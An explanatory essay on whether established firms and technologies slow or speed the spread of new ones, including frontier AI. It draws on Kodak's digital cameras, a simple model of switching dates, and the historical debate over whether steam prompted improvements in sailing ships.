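# Whether incumbent adaptation slows or speeds the diffusion of frontier AI

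## What the question asks

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among users and uses once it is available. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) surveys what economists and sociologists know about diffusion and finds that it is often slow and that its speed varies widely. In the United States, the clothes washer took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of households to three quarters, while the video recorder took fewer than ten.

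How fast a new technology spreads depends partly on the technology already in place. Households in the 1920s could wash clothes in a manual machine but had no good substitute for a radio, which Hall gives as one reason radio spread so much faster than the electric washing machine. The existing technology, called the incumbent, can also improve. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that a threatened technology often improves in a "last gasp" that slows the spread of its rival. Writers on innovation call this the sailing-ship effect, after sailing ships, which kept improving in the age of steam.

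An incumbent firm, meaning one already established in a market, can respond to a threatening new technology by improving its old product, which should delay replacement. It can also use its existing customers, sales staff and known name to sell the new technology, which should hasten replacement. Whether incumbents slow or speed the diffusion of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the products built on them) depends on which effect is larger, and the answer may well differ between markets.

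### From invention to replacement

Photography is a convenient example because the change from film to digital cameras is largely complete. In 1975, Steve Sasson, an engineer at the film maker Eastman Kodak, built the first portable digital camera. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, it was the size of a toaster, took black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and needed 23 seconds to store each one on a cassette tape.

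Availability begins when customers can buy the technology. Kodak's first digital camera for the public came out in 1991, sixteen years after the digital camera was invented. The system converted an ordinary Nikon and cost about $20,000. Kodak intended it mainly for photojournalists and government surveillance.

Adoption is a particular user's decision to start using the technology. By the end of 2002, about 21% of American households had a digital camera, according to trade association figures in the trade paper TWICE. Replacement means that the new technology takes over from the old, and one common test is whether it outsells the old one. The University of Tokyo's *From film to digital* uses industry data to show that worldwide shipments of digital cameras passed those of film cameras around 2002, about eleven years after Kodak's first commercial digital camera. A claim that a technology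 "has taken over" can therefore be true of its sales even when most households do not yet own it.

The share of users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off as few potential users remain. One explanation is that users differ in how much they stand to gain, so they adopt at different times as the technology gets cheaper or better. Another is that they hear about it from one another. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American factories in 1898 and levelled off near 90% about four decades later, presumably because other motors still suited a few specialised jobs.

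Incumbents can change any part of this curve. A company that keeps an invention off the market delays the start. One that improves the old product slows the rise, and one that finds a lasting use for the old product lowers the level at which the curve flattens.

### The technology and the firm

Most of the confusion about incumbents comes from conflating incumbent technologies, such as film, with incumbent firms, such as Kodak. A good example is the popular story that Kodak invented the digital camera, failed to understand it, stuck with film and went bankrupt.

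Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, rejects this account. Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003 and so has a stake in the matter, but sales figures support the central point. Kodak's managers tracked how fast digital media were displacing film, and they set up a separate division that won a leading share of the digital camera market. In 2003, shipments of point-and-shoot digital cameras rose 71%, to 47.9 million. The film makers Kodak and Fuji, which had the most to lose from digital photography, together sold nearly a quarter of the world's digital cameras that year (12% and 11.6%), according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by the Taipei Times (2004).

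Kodak invested heavily in copiers, pharmaceuticals and digital products for decades but still went bankrupt in 2012, as Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025) recount in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*. Shih puts much of the blame on the nature of the new technology. Film was so hard to make that only two competitors could seriously challenge Kodak, whereas a good engineer could assemble a digital camera from parts that anyone could buy. Hundreds of companies entered the market, profits shrank, and then smartphones took most of the sales. Kodak's failure is therefore evidence of how hard it was to make money from digital cameras, but it is little help in judging whether Kodak slowed their spread.

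In other industries, the old firms did well even as the old technology lost ground. *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies* (Birkinshaw, 2023) followed 58 leading firms in six industries from 1990 to 2020. The large drug companies in the sample had built their business on chemistry, and most were slow to invest in biotechnology. By 2020 each drew at least a tenth of its drug sales from biological drugs, and they had mostly outperformed the biotechnology start-ups.

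A single firm can also both speed and slow the diffusion of a new technology. The carmakers in Birkinshaw's sample all planned to bring out electric models faster while selling petrol and diesel cars for as long as they could. Calling such a company a "resister" or an "adopter" leaves out part of what it does, so it is safer to classify actions than companies.

### Four responses

An incumbent's most direct response is to improve the old technology. Adner and Snow (2010) call this "racing" in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, and it is expected to slow diffusion. Hall's account of the adopter's decision explains why even a modest improvement can matter. A user usually chooses between adopting now and adopting later. Much of what adoption requires, such as time spent learning a new system, comes at the start and cannot be recovered, so there is some value in waiting until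 the benefits are clearer. If the old product is good enough for another year, the user loses less by waiting, even if the new one is clearly better.

An old technology may improve for reasons unrelated to its rival. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposed examples of improvement driven by a competitive threat and found that the threat had driven neither. Any improvement can delay the new technology, but it counts as a response only if the new technology's threat provoked it.

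Incumbents can also retreat to uses where the old technology is still better. Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, repeats two examples from Adner and Snow: hospitals kept one-way pagers because their low-powered signals interfere less with medical equipment, and many audiophiles prefer the sound of vinyl records. Film has found a similar niche. Kodak brought out a new colour negative film for motion pictures in April 2026, and the British company that makes ILFORD film raised its revenue by 15% in 2025, to £30.86 million, according to Pageau (2026), in *U.K. film manufacturer Harman Technology reports 15% sales growth*. Retreat should slightly lower the ceiling of the S-curve but do little to slow adoption in the main market, and it may even speed it. Shih recalls that when Kodak discontinued types of film because volumes were falling, the photographers who had used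 them, especially professionals, moved to digital.

The third response is to adopt the new technology, which should speed diffusion. The drug companies brought to biotechnology their experience with clinical trials and regulators and their worldwide sales forces, which a small laboratory would have needed years to build. The strength of the effect depends on how hard the firm then sells the technology, since a firm can own it without spreading it. Kodak's marketing department told Sasson that the company could sell the digital camera but would not, because it would reduce film sales.

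Hybrid products combine elements of an old technology and a new one, so they fall between improving the old and adopting the new. Some makers of carburettors, which mixed fuel and air in car engines, combined them with the electronic fuel injection that was displacing them. A hybrid keeps the old technology in use for longer but also gives makers and users practice with the new one, so on balance it could either slow or speed the new technology's diffusion.

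Finally, an incumbent can block the new technology by lobbying regulators to restrict it, buying a young competitor to shut it down, or refusing to supply something the competitor needs. Blocking is expected to slow diffusion, potentially by a great deal, because a successful block denies the technology even to eager users. But protecting a firm does not always block the technology. Banking licences sheltered established banks from online-only challengers, most of which failed, according to Birkinshaw. Internet banking spread anyway, because the established banks offered it themselves.

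### The incumbents that frontier AI faces

AI develops in stages much like those in the camera's history. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, and the law review site Jotwell applies their scheme to legal work. The next large language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

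The first kind of incumbent is the incumbent technology, which includes both existing tools and human labour. In a law firm, it consists of the searchable database, the stock of standard contracts and the hours of junior lawyers. Unlike film, lawyers can learn new skills, use AI in their own work, or press for rules that reserve certain tasks to people.

Companies with established customers, such as the publisher that sells the database and the law firm that sells the advice, are incumbents in the sense that Kodak was, and all four responses are open to them. The publisher might improve its ordinary search, concentrate on material that an AI model handles badly, build a model into the product lawyers already use, or refuse AI developers access to its archive.

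The leading AI developers are incumbents too, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have users whom a rival's better model could attract. In this contest the old product and the new one are both frontier AI, which reverses one of the expectations above. A company that improves its photographic film slows the spread of digital cameras, but a developer that answers a rival by improving its own model gives users more capable AI to adopt, and probably sooner. This haste may also reduce the safety margin, meaning the testing, safeguards and time for outsiders to prepare beyond the minimum needed to deploy a system without serious harm.

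One company can be an incumbent in more than one of these senses. Google has a search business that AI chatbots threaten, and it also develops such chatbots.

### Slower or faster than what

Saying that a response slowed diffusion means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the response. Philosophers and economists call the second history the counterfactual. Nobody observes it, and it is easy to substitute something else for it.

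The impression that a technology spread slowly is the most common substitute for evidence that incumbent adaptation delayed it, but slow diffusion can have other causes. Electric power took about 40 years to spread through American manufacturing. Hall, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, attributes much of this to the factories, which had to change their layout and reassign tasks before electricity became worthwhile. Economists call such burdens switching costs, meaning what a user must spend or give up to change technologies, beyond the price of the new one. These costs would have slowed electrification even if every maker of steam engines had gone out of business in 1898.

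Kodak's decision not to sell Sasson's camera raises the same difficulty. Suppose the company had put it on the market in 1976. Sasson thought then that digital pictures were 15 to 20 years from matching film, hardly any household had a computer, and people could view the pictures only on a television set. Kodak's first commercial model arrived in 1991, at the early end of that forecast. So the wish to protect film probably didn't delay digital photography much, although camera makers might have learned something from selling a crude camera earlier and produced better ones sooner.

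Claims that an incumbent sped things up need the same scrutiny. Kodak had 12% of digital camera sales in 2003, but many of its buyers would otherwise have bought a Sony, which led the market, rather than stayed with film. Sales figures don't show Kodak's contribution to diffusion, which was the customers who would have waited without it, plus any effect its competition had on other makers' prices and designs.

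Researchers can still estimate how fast a new technology would have spread without incumbent adaptation. *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, a study of American carburettor makers between 1979 and 1992, points out that an incumbent's efforts look futile in hindsight because the old technology eventually lost, even if they changed when it lost. INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research, *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, puts the delay to fuel injection at about 25%, or one year, during which some 18% of car models kept carburettors they would otherwise have given up. The accuracy of that estimate depends on its assumption about how quickly carmakers would have switched if the carburettor had stayed as it was.

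## A simple model of delay

Measuring how long an incumbent delayed its rival requires a date when users would otherwise have switched. A short formula gives this date and shows why the same improvement to an old technology can delay its replacement by decades in one market and by a few weeks in another. The numbers in the worked example are illustrative, not estimates for any real technology.

### The switching date

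Suppose users judge a technology by its value per unit of cost, such as the hours of light a household gets for a dollar. When the new technology goes on sale, its value per unit of cost is V and the old technology's is GV, where G is greater than 1. These values then grow at steady rates, gN for the new technology and gO for the old.

These are continuous growth rates, meaning the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. A technology that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or 0.693, and one that improves by 5% a year has a rate of ln 1.05, or 0.049.

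Because of switching costs, users will not move for a slight advantage. Let s be the factor by which the new technology must beat the old one before a user moves. It equals 1 if switching costs nothing, and 2 if the new technology has to be twice as good. The user switches at the time T when

V·e^(gN·T) = s·G·V·e^(gO·T)

V cancels, and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(sG) / (gN − gO)

The numerator is the gap the new technology has to close, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes. If gO is at least as large as gN, a new technology that starts behind never catches up, so it never replaces the old one.

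### A fast case and a slow one

Let G be 4 and s be 2, so the new technology has to improve eightfold relative to the old one. If the new one doubles every year while the old one does not improve, it needs three doublings, and T is 3.0 years. If the new one improves by 5% a year instead, T is 42.6 years.

If the old technology improves by 3% a year, T rises to 3.13 years in the fast case, a delay of about seven weeks. In the slow case it rises to 108 years, because the old technology's progress cancels about three fifths of the new one's. Steady improvement lengthens the wait by the fraction gO/(gN − gO), so the proportional delay depends on how fast the old technology improves relative to the new one. An old technology that improves a fifth as fast adds 25% to the wait, which happens to be the delay that INSEAD researchers estimated for fuel injection.

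A single large jump, by contrast, lengthens both waits by the same proportion. If the old technology becomes six times better once and then stops improving, T grows by ln 6/(gN − gO), which is 2.6 years in the fast case and 36.7 in the slow one, an 86% increase in each. An incumbent facing a very fast rival therefore gains almost nothing from routine improvement and needs a breakthrough, as the gas industry had with the incandescent mantle.

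| Change to the example | T if the new technology doubles yearly | T if it improves 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old technology stands still | 3.0 years | 42.6 years |
| Old technology improves 3% a year | 3.13 years | 108 years |
| Old technology improves sixfold, once | 5.6 years | 79.3 years |
| Switching-cost factor falls from 2 to 1.1 | 2.1 years | 30.4 years |

Real technologies cover this whole range. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists measured improvement rates for 28 fields of technology, from 3% to 65% a year. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate rates for nearly every field. These estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages client-server networks. Most of the fastest fields are software.

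### The same firm on both sides

The last row of the table shows how an established supplier can make the switch happen sooner. Suppose the supplier builds the new technology into software that an office already uses, so staff keep their files and most of their habits. If this cuts s from 2 to 1.1, the switch comes 0.86 years sooner in the fast case and about 12 years sooner in the slow one.

A firm may well do this while also improving its old product by 3% a year. Together, the two actions cut T from 3.0 years to 2.2 in the fast case but raise it from 42.6 years to 77 in the slow case. The same incumbent behaviour can therefore speed or slow replacement, depending on the technology.

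The two actions may also be hard to separate. According to *The hybrid dilemma* (2025), which examines petrol, hybrid and battery cars, established manufacturers can put off a full transition for longer by building parts of the emerging technology into a hybrid. In the formula, the familiar product lowers s, but the borrowed parts raise gO. In the slow case, an improvement of only 1.4% a year in the old technology would cancel the gain from the lower switching cost. In the fast case, it would take 22% a year.

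### When lost sales slow the newcomer

The formula takes the new technology's growth rate as given, but a technology often improves because people buy it. Makers learn by producing it, and users find faults that the makers then correct. David's *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* describes the second process, which Rosenberg named "learning by using".

This creates a feedback that Pearson (2006) applied to low-carbon energy in *The Sailing Ship Effect and its Potential Influence on Energy Transitions*. When an incumbent technology improves, the newcomer sells less, so it moves more slowly down its experience curve, which relates its cost to the total number of units ever made. Forecasts that leave this out will overestimate how far the newcomer spreads, and governments that subsidise it until it can compete will pay more than they planned.

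Suppose that each doubling of cumulative output cuts the newcomer's unit cost by 20%. If the incumbent then cuts its price by 20%, the newcomer has to produce twice as many units before it can match that price. After a second 20% cut, it has to produce four times the original number. A modest improvement in the old technology can thus delay break-even considerably, especially if the newcomer's sales are growing slowly.

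Pearson quotes the International Energy Agency's (2003) answer to this worry. The agency argued that some important incumbent technologies are so old that it is reasonable to assume their costs no longer fall with experience, and that even where they do, extra sales cut costs faster for a new technology than for an old one. The second point is arithmetically sound, because a technology with few past sales can double its total output quickly. But it applies to an incumbent moving along its existing experience curve, and Pearson was concerned about an incumbent that jumps to a lower one. The agency's argument therefore gives good reason to expect the new technology to win eventually, but less reason to expect it to do so on time.

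Even a slight loss of learning matters when the two growth rates are close. If the old technology's 3% improvement also lowers the new one's rate from 5% to 4.5%, T in the slow case rises from 108 years to 144. The feedback also works in the newcomer's favour, because an established supplier that wins it early customers gives it experience as well as sales. David, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, notes that small early advantages can accumulate until the market locks in one technology and shuts out its rival.

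### Waiting for a better version

Buyers may also wait because they expect the new technology to improve. Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1983) that economists had neglected such expectations, and that delay which looks irrational often makes sense once one knows what improvements buyers expected.

A buyer is considering a $100,000 machine when the interest rate is 5%. If the price is stable, waiting a year saves $5,000 in interest, so buying now is worthwhile if the machine will save more than that in its first year. If the buyer expects the price to fall by 30% over the year, waiting saves $35,000, and the machine must save seven times as much to justify buying now. Rapid improvement in the new technology therefore has two opposite effects. It raises gN, which brings the switching date closer, but it also raises the advantage that buyers demand before they commit,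 which acts like a higher s.

David concludes that a government programme to speed up innovation in machinery may delay adoption, because firms fear that whatever they buy will soon be obsolete. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested a model in which firms expect better versions of a technology and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

Waiting is worth most when the buyer cannot recover the costs of adopting and is unsure of the benefits. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) cites a 1998 thesis by Adela Luque, which found that measures of uncertainty helped to predict which American factories adopted robotics and computer-aided design. A customer who can cancel a subscription next month has much less reason to wait, although they would still lose the time spent on training and reorganising work.

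On balance, faster improvement seems to speed diffusion. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, compared 18 products used in American homes, farms and hospitals, from cars to medical scanners. Products whose core technology improved faster also spread faster, although the link weakened in the later stages of diffusion. The study was not designed to isolate the waiting effect, but any such effect was too weak to reverse the overall pattern. All 18 products eventually reached more than half of their potential users, so the sample includes no technology that failed because buyers kept waiting.

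### From one date to a gradual curve

The formula gives a date for a single user, but G and s differ among users. David lists differences in energy prices, labour contracts, scale of production and borrowing terms, any of which can make a new method pay in one factory years before it pays in another.

A firm that already owns a working plant compares that plant's running costs with the full cost of a new one, so its G is higher than that of a firm starting from nothing. David gives the example of British soda makers in the late nineteenth century, who were slow to replace the older Leblanc process with the Solvay process largely because their existing plants were already paid for and still covered their running costs.

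Suppose sG is 8 for the middle user but ranges from 2 to 32 across the market. In the fast case, where the old technology does not improve, the first user switches after one year and the last after five. In the slow case, the first switches after 14 years and the last after 71. If most users are near the middle and few are at the extremes, the number who have switched follows the familiar S-curve. Time to dominance, the number of years until the new technology's yearly sales exceed the old one's, is then about as long as the middle user takes to switch, provided that users buy similar amounts each year.

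The type of improvement also affects the shape of the curve. A one-off improvement in the old technology, if it comes before anyone has switched, delays every user's switch by the same number of years. Steady improvement both delays switching and stretches the curve, because it delays the most reluctant users the most. At 3% a year, the switching dates in the slow case range from 36 to 180 years.

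Hall and Khan derive an S-curve from similar assumptions: users' valuations follow a bell curve, the cost of the new product is constant or falling, and each user adopts when the value exceeds the cost. The models that David helped to develop describe a "moving equilibrium", in which everyone who would gain from switching has already switched, and their number grows as the technology improves. In these models, slow diffusion does not show that managers are ignorant or timid. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied 12 new processes in American coal, steel, brewing and railways, and found that nine took ten years or longer to reach all the major firms, including five that took more than twenty.

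The rival explanation, that users hear about the technology from one another, produces the same S-curve, so we cannot tell from its shape alone which explanation is right. This matters for judging incumbents because, if lack of information holds users back, an established firm can speed diffusion by telling its customers about the new product. Improving the old product would then delay only the users who already know about the new one.

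### A model in which firms choose how hard to fight

The formula takes the old technology's growth rate as an input. The economist Nicola De Liso and the physicist Giovanni Filatrella instead treated it as the result of a decision. *On Technology Competition* (De Liso and Filatrella, 2008) presented the first formal model of the sailing-ship effect, and *Predicting one type of technological motion?* (Filatrella and De Liso, 2019) restated its equations and reported results from running it with many different settings.

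One firm sells the old technology and another sells the new one, in a market of fixed size. Price p and unit cost c never change, so the firms compete only on performance, P. Each chooses its research spending, R, to maximise

profit = (p − c)q − R(1 + r)

where q is the quantity it sells and r is the interest rate on the money it borrows. Research raises performance in the next period to

P + γR·exp(−M/(M − P))

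γ measures how efficiently the firm turns money into performance, and M is the physical limit on performance, P. The exponential term shrinks towards zero as P approaches M, so each further gain costs more, and eventually the firm stops paying for further gains. A firm's market share is its performance divided by the sum of both firms' performance.

A monopolist in this model spends nothing on research, because it already has every customer. Once a rival appears, the incumbent can win back market share by improving performance, so the old technology starts to improve. The new technology then overtakes it later, and at a higher level of performance, than if the old one had stayed the same. The share rule also implies that an incumbent with a given product gains most from extra performance when its rival is about equally good. It gains less when the rival is much weaker and has few customers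 to lose, or much stronger and hard to win customers from.

The new technology does not always win, even with a ceiling five times as high. In one set of runs, the old firm's research efficiency was 2.55, and the new technology took the lead in the long run only if the new firm's was above about 2. In another set, the old firm borrowed at 10%, and the new firm came out ahead only if it borrowed at less than 30%. Above that rate, the new firm gave up research too early and its technology stayed inferior, so a cautious bank could make the delay permanent by charging too much interest.

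The winning technology also takes only part of the market. When both firms borrowed at 10%, the new technology's final performance was 0.203 and the old one's was 0.173, which gives the new technology about 54% of the market under the model's share rule. Its share would be larger if customers were more sensitive to quality. *On delayed technological shifts* (2011), a later version by the same pair, adds a "memory effect" to represent users' reluctance to switch and other forces that favour the old technology. This effect plays a role close to that of s in the simple formula.

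The model is not evidence that threatened technologies improve faster. De Liso and Filatrella assume that the incumbent does no research before its rival arrives, so every later improvement in the model is a response to the threat. Real companies usually have other reasons to improve their products, which was Howells's objection to the historical examples.

### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption of steady growth has fairly good support. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) finds that technologies improve at reasonably consistent rates over time, and that one improving much faster than its competitor almost always comes to dominate. But these rates are measured over long periods, and a sailing-ship effect is a few years in which a threatened technology improves faster than usual. The assumption is therefore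 safest for the new technology and weakest for the old one while it is under threat, which is the period that matters most.

A single measure of value is harder to defend. When Pearson compared flash memory with hard disks in 2006, flash was faster, lighter, sturdier and silent, but it cost more. Some observers expected hard disks to remain the main choice for at least a few years for anyone who wanted more than 20 gigabytes. A user who cared about weight could already have preferred flash, while one who wanted a large archive had years to wait. Averaging the two would not have predicted either decision. Similarly, a frontier AI model's benchmark score may rise much faster than its value to a particular office.

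It is less clear whether growth rates are independent of sales. Woo and Magee found that technologies kept improving at much the same pace after sales of the products levelled off, which suggests that improvement depends mainly on time and on the nature of the technology. If so, Pearson's feedback would be weak. However, they measured the broad technology behind each product, which may have had many other uses, and they looked at the late stage of diffusion, whereas Pearson was concerned with sales lost at the start. An experience curve also produces steady improvement when total output grows by a constant percentage each year, so the two explanations are easy to confuse.

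The old technology's rate of improvement may also depend on its rival. In *The hybrid dilemma*, petrol and diesel cars developed further in a scenario that favoured battery cars, with higher oil prices, than in the baseline.

Finally, the formula gives the date when a user wants to switch, but the user can switch then only if someone can supply the new technology. Bessen and Nuvolari's *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* studies three nineteenth-century cases in which old and new methods coexisted for a decade or more. A common reason was a shortage of people with the skills to build, install and run the new equipment. While that shortage lasted, the old producers' costs largely set the market price, so firms using the new method earned high profits without driving out firms using the old one. An improvement in the old technology during such a shortage may cause no delay,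 because the users it keeps could not have switched yet.

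## Sailing ships and steamships

Robert Fulton's steamboat first travelled up the Hudson River in 1807, yet sailing ships kept carrying international cargo on a large scale until about 1910. During that century, sailing ships became bigger, faster and stronger. Many writers credit the steamship with these improvements, but historians disagree about whether the sailing-ship effect occurred in shipping.

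### Where the idea came from

S. C. Gilfillan, an American sociologist who studied invention, described the pattern in *Inventing the Ship* (1935). He noticed that the sailing ship reached its finest form just before it disappeared, and he thought this was "partly vouchsafed by her supplanter, the steamer". W. H. Ward named the pattern in a 1967 article in a physicists' bulletin. Ward claimed that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship appeared than in the previous 300.

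Ward claimed that sailing ships improved at a faster pace, which could have happened for many reasons. Gilfillan attributed the improvement to steam, but steam could have helped sail without anyone intending it, for instance when a steam tug towed a sailing ship out of harbour. *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2021) defines the effect more strictly, as improvements "intentionally sought" when a competing technology emerges.

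Ward's comparison also assumes that sailing ships had changed little before steam, as economic historians long believed. In *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2017) tested that belief with daily logbook entries from the Royal Navy and the East India Company, which ran Britain's trade with Asia. The logs record each ship's position and the wind, so they could compare speeds in similar weather. In light winds, ships sailed hardly any faster in the 1820s than in 1750, but in moderate and fresh winds they sailed nearly a third faster. Kelly and Ó Gráda attribute this mainly to better sails and rigging and to stronger hulls, which let captains set more sail safely.

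British sailing ships were therefore improving well before regular steamer service across the Atlantic began, more than thirty years after Fulton's first trip. Ward's contrast fits the Dutch better, since their voyages to the East Indies became only 10% shorter between 1595 and 1795.

The East India Company's record also counts against Filatrella and De Liso's assumption that a monopolist does no research until a rival appears. The company had a legal monopoly on British trade with India until 1813, and on trade with China for the rest of the period Kelly and Ó Gráda examined, yet its ships kept getting faster.

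### Why sail lasted so long

*The Wind of Change* (Pascali 2014) recounts that steam first displaced sail on short routes and in the passenger trade. Early engines burned so much coal that on long voyages the fuel took the place of paying cargo. *The Collier Problem* (Woods 2024) gives the example of steamers sailing from the US east coast around Cape Horn to Coronel, Chile, where local coal was plentiful. The voyage was 8,141 nautical miles and required 1,400 tons of coal, enough to fill 48% of the enclosed space of an average American steamer of 1890. That space also had to hold the engines and the crew.

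Steamers could refuel along the way, but someone had to bring coal to the refuelling ports. For much of the century, steamers burned too much coal to deliver it to distant ports economically, so sailing ships supplied the coaling stations that made long steam voyages possible. By one estimate that Woods quotes, the British steamship line P&O needed 170 sailing ships carrying coal to keep 50 steamers running.

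The arrangement lasted into the twentieth century. Woods found 1,813 sailing ships with a recorded cargo in Lloyd's lists of ships lost between 1900 and 1904. About a quarter were carrying coal, often to ports with coaling stations. In the 1900 list, the steamers carrying coal as cargo were mostly on runs of less than 1,000 miles.

Steam became competitive on longer routes as engines improved. The Scottish firm of Randolph and Elder patented a compound engine in 1853, which used the same steam in more than one cylinder and so got more work from each ton of coal. To work well, it needed higher-pressure boilers, which arrived only in the 1860s. According to Pascali, the average British steamship's coal use per unit of power fell by more than half between 1855 and 1870.

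Woods reports that the distance beyond which a steamer cost more to run than a sailing ship rose from as little as 2,500 nautical miles in 1850 to 8,600 in 1890, or by about 150 nautical miles a year. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, also helped steam, because sailing ships could not sail through it. But the economic historian Knick Harley described in 1971 how sailing ships persisted on the longer routes to India, China and Australasia after the canal opened.

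Once steam could compete on long routes, shipbuilders switched quickly. Sailing ships made up more than two-thirds of the tonnage built in the 1860s but only 15% in the early 1870s. Steam therefore became dominant a little over 60 years after Fulton's boat. By the end of the 1880s, sail survived only in round-the-world trade and on routes to Australia and the west coast of the Americas.

The historian Gerald Graham argued in *The Ascendancy Of The Sailing Ship 1850-85* (1956) that better sailing ships only partly explained this long survival. He gave more weight to the "long and costly delays" in developing an effective high-pressure engine for iron ships (quoted in Hatton, 2024, *Sailing Ship Technology, Navigation and the Duration of Voyages to Australia, 1848-85*). If he was right, sailing ships would have lasted for decades on the longest routes even without improving.

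### Whether steam was the cause

Howells argued that sailing ships and steamships mostly served different trades in the 1860s and 1870s, so they did not compete directly. He suggested that sailing ships improved because sailing-ship firms were competing with one another, and he concluded that the sailing-ship effect is probably rare, if it occurs in any industry at all.

The Atlantic mail service provides some support for his explanation. Kelly and Ó Gráda found that British sailing packets, which carried mail to and from New York, became only 15% faster between 1750 and 1829. American sailing packets entered the trade in the 1820s, and by the 1840s the fastest packets were 50% faster than those of the 1750s. The timing suggests that competition from other sailing ships contributed more to this increase in speed than steam did.

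But the division between markets shifted over time. A sailing ship on a 5,000-mile route faced little competition from steam in 1850, yet steamers could undercut it well before 1890. Its owner could see that coming and had a reason to order a better ship.

Steam and sail also competed directly for some long-distance passengers. In 1852 the sailing ship *Marco Polo* carried 930 passengers from Liverpool to Melbourne in 74 days and beat the steamer *Australia* by a week in each direction. That voyage was exceptional, but it shows that emigrants to Australia could already choose between sail and steam. Howells's argument is therefore strongest for bulk cargo on the longest routes and weaker for passengers and for routes near the limit of steam's range.

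Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, based his objection on timing. He combined quantitative evidence with a review of maritime history and concluded that merchant sailing ships modernised before steamships became effective competitors. If the dates are right, steam did not prompt the main improvements.

The argument depends on what counts as an "effective" competitor. Steamers were competitive on short crossings decades before they could carry cargo cheaply to Australia. Mendonça's dates are strong evidence against the idea that sail improved because steam was already taking its trade, but weaker evidence against the possibility that builders responded years ahead because they expected steam to improve.

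De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reported that their new statistical analysis of the contest between sail and steam, which they say lasted about 60 years, confirmed the effect. Two of them had developed the formal model of the effect and so had an interest in the result, just as Mendonça had an interest in defending his earlier finding. Statistics of this kind can show that two technologies changed together, or that one changed first, but cannot easily show that builders acted intentionally, which the 2021 definition requires.

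### A statistical test of who led whom

Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, asked whether changes in steamships helped predict later changes in sailing ships. Their data cover the British merchant fleet from 1865 to 1914. For sailing ships and steamships separately, they divided each year's total tonnage by the number of ships to get an average size, then calculated how much that average had grown since the year before. Size matters commercially because a larger hull usually carries each ton of cargo more cheaply.

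Their first method, a vector autoregression, tests for straight-line relationships. It predicts this year's growth in sailing-ship size from last year's growth in sailing ships, steamships and the British economy, giving each a fixed weight, and does the same for steamships. If last year's steamship growth improves the prediction for sailing ships, economists say that steam "Granger-causes" sail. Despite the name, this only shows that steam helps predict sail, and a third factor could be driving both.

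Damásio and Mendonça found no such link in either direction (p = 0.47 and 0.61). A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if none exists, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

The estimate for steam's effect on sail was −0.05, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.10. Taken literally, this means that if steamship growth was 10 percentage points higher in one year, sailing-ship growth was half a point lower in the next. The true effect could easily be zero, but a gain of much more than 1.5 points is unlikely. This is fairly good evidence against a large response within a year, but a shipbuilder might take several years to design and launch a better ship.

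A straight-line method can also miss more complicated relationships, such as one in which sailing ships changed only after unusually large jumps in steamship size. To look for these, Damásio and Mendonça used a Markov model, which predicts the next state of a system from its present one. For each type of ship and for the economy, they sorted the years into five equal groups, or states, from very slow growth to very fast. They then counted how often each state of steam came just before each state of sail. If very fast steamship growth usually came before one state of sail, for example, knowing steam's state would help to predict sail's.

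The model combines the frequencies for sail, steam and the economy, weighting each by how much it helps the prediction. The table lists these weights, with standard errors in brackets.

| Last year's growth in | Weight in predicting sailing ships | Weight in predicting steamships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing-ship size | 4.66 (2.57) | 7.07 (4.03) |
| Steamship size | 5.47 (1.96) | 7.89 (3.72) |
| The British economy | 4.47 (2.86) | 5.38 (2.69) |

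Damásio and Mendonça conclude that steam led and sail followed. The weight of steam in predicting sail is 2.8 times its standard error, while the weight of sail in predicting steam is only 1.8 times its standard error. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

However, the evidence that influence ran only from steam to sail is weak. The estimated weight of sail in predicting steam is 7.07, larger than the 5.47 for steam in predicting sail. It misses the usual threshold for statistical significance only because it is less precise, so the data do not rule out that sail influenced steam just as strongly.

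The sample is also small. Fifty years of data give 48 pairs of consecutive growth rates, spread over 25 combinations of steam's state and sail's next state. With about two cases per combination, some apparent patterns will arise by chance. The patterns were also tested on the same years used to find them, which makes chance patterns look more reliable than they are.

The larger problem is that the weights do not show whether sail grew faster or slower after a good year for steam. *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2018), an earlier study that used the same method, explains that a weight's size measures only how important a variable is. The result for 1865 to 1914 therefore means that steam's growth helped to predict sail's, but the sailing-ship effect requires sail to have grown faster after steam did well.

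The earlier study, which covers 1814 to 1865, suggests the opposite. The straight-line test again found no link, but in the Markov model sail's past growth helped predict steam's, while steam's did not help predict sail's. Damásio and Mendonça interpret this as a sign that steamship builders learned from sailing ships. Most of the 50 years in Ward's claim fall within this earlier period, when the model detects no influence of steam on sail.

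### What average size leaves out

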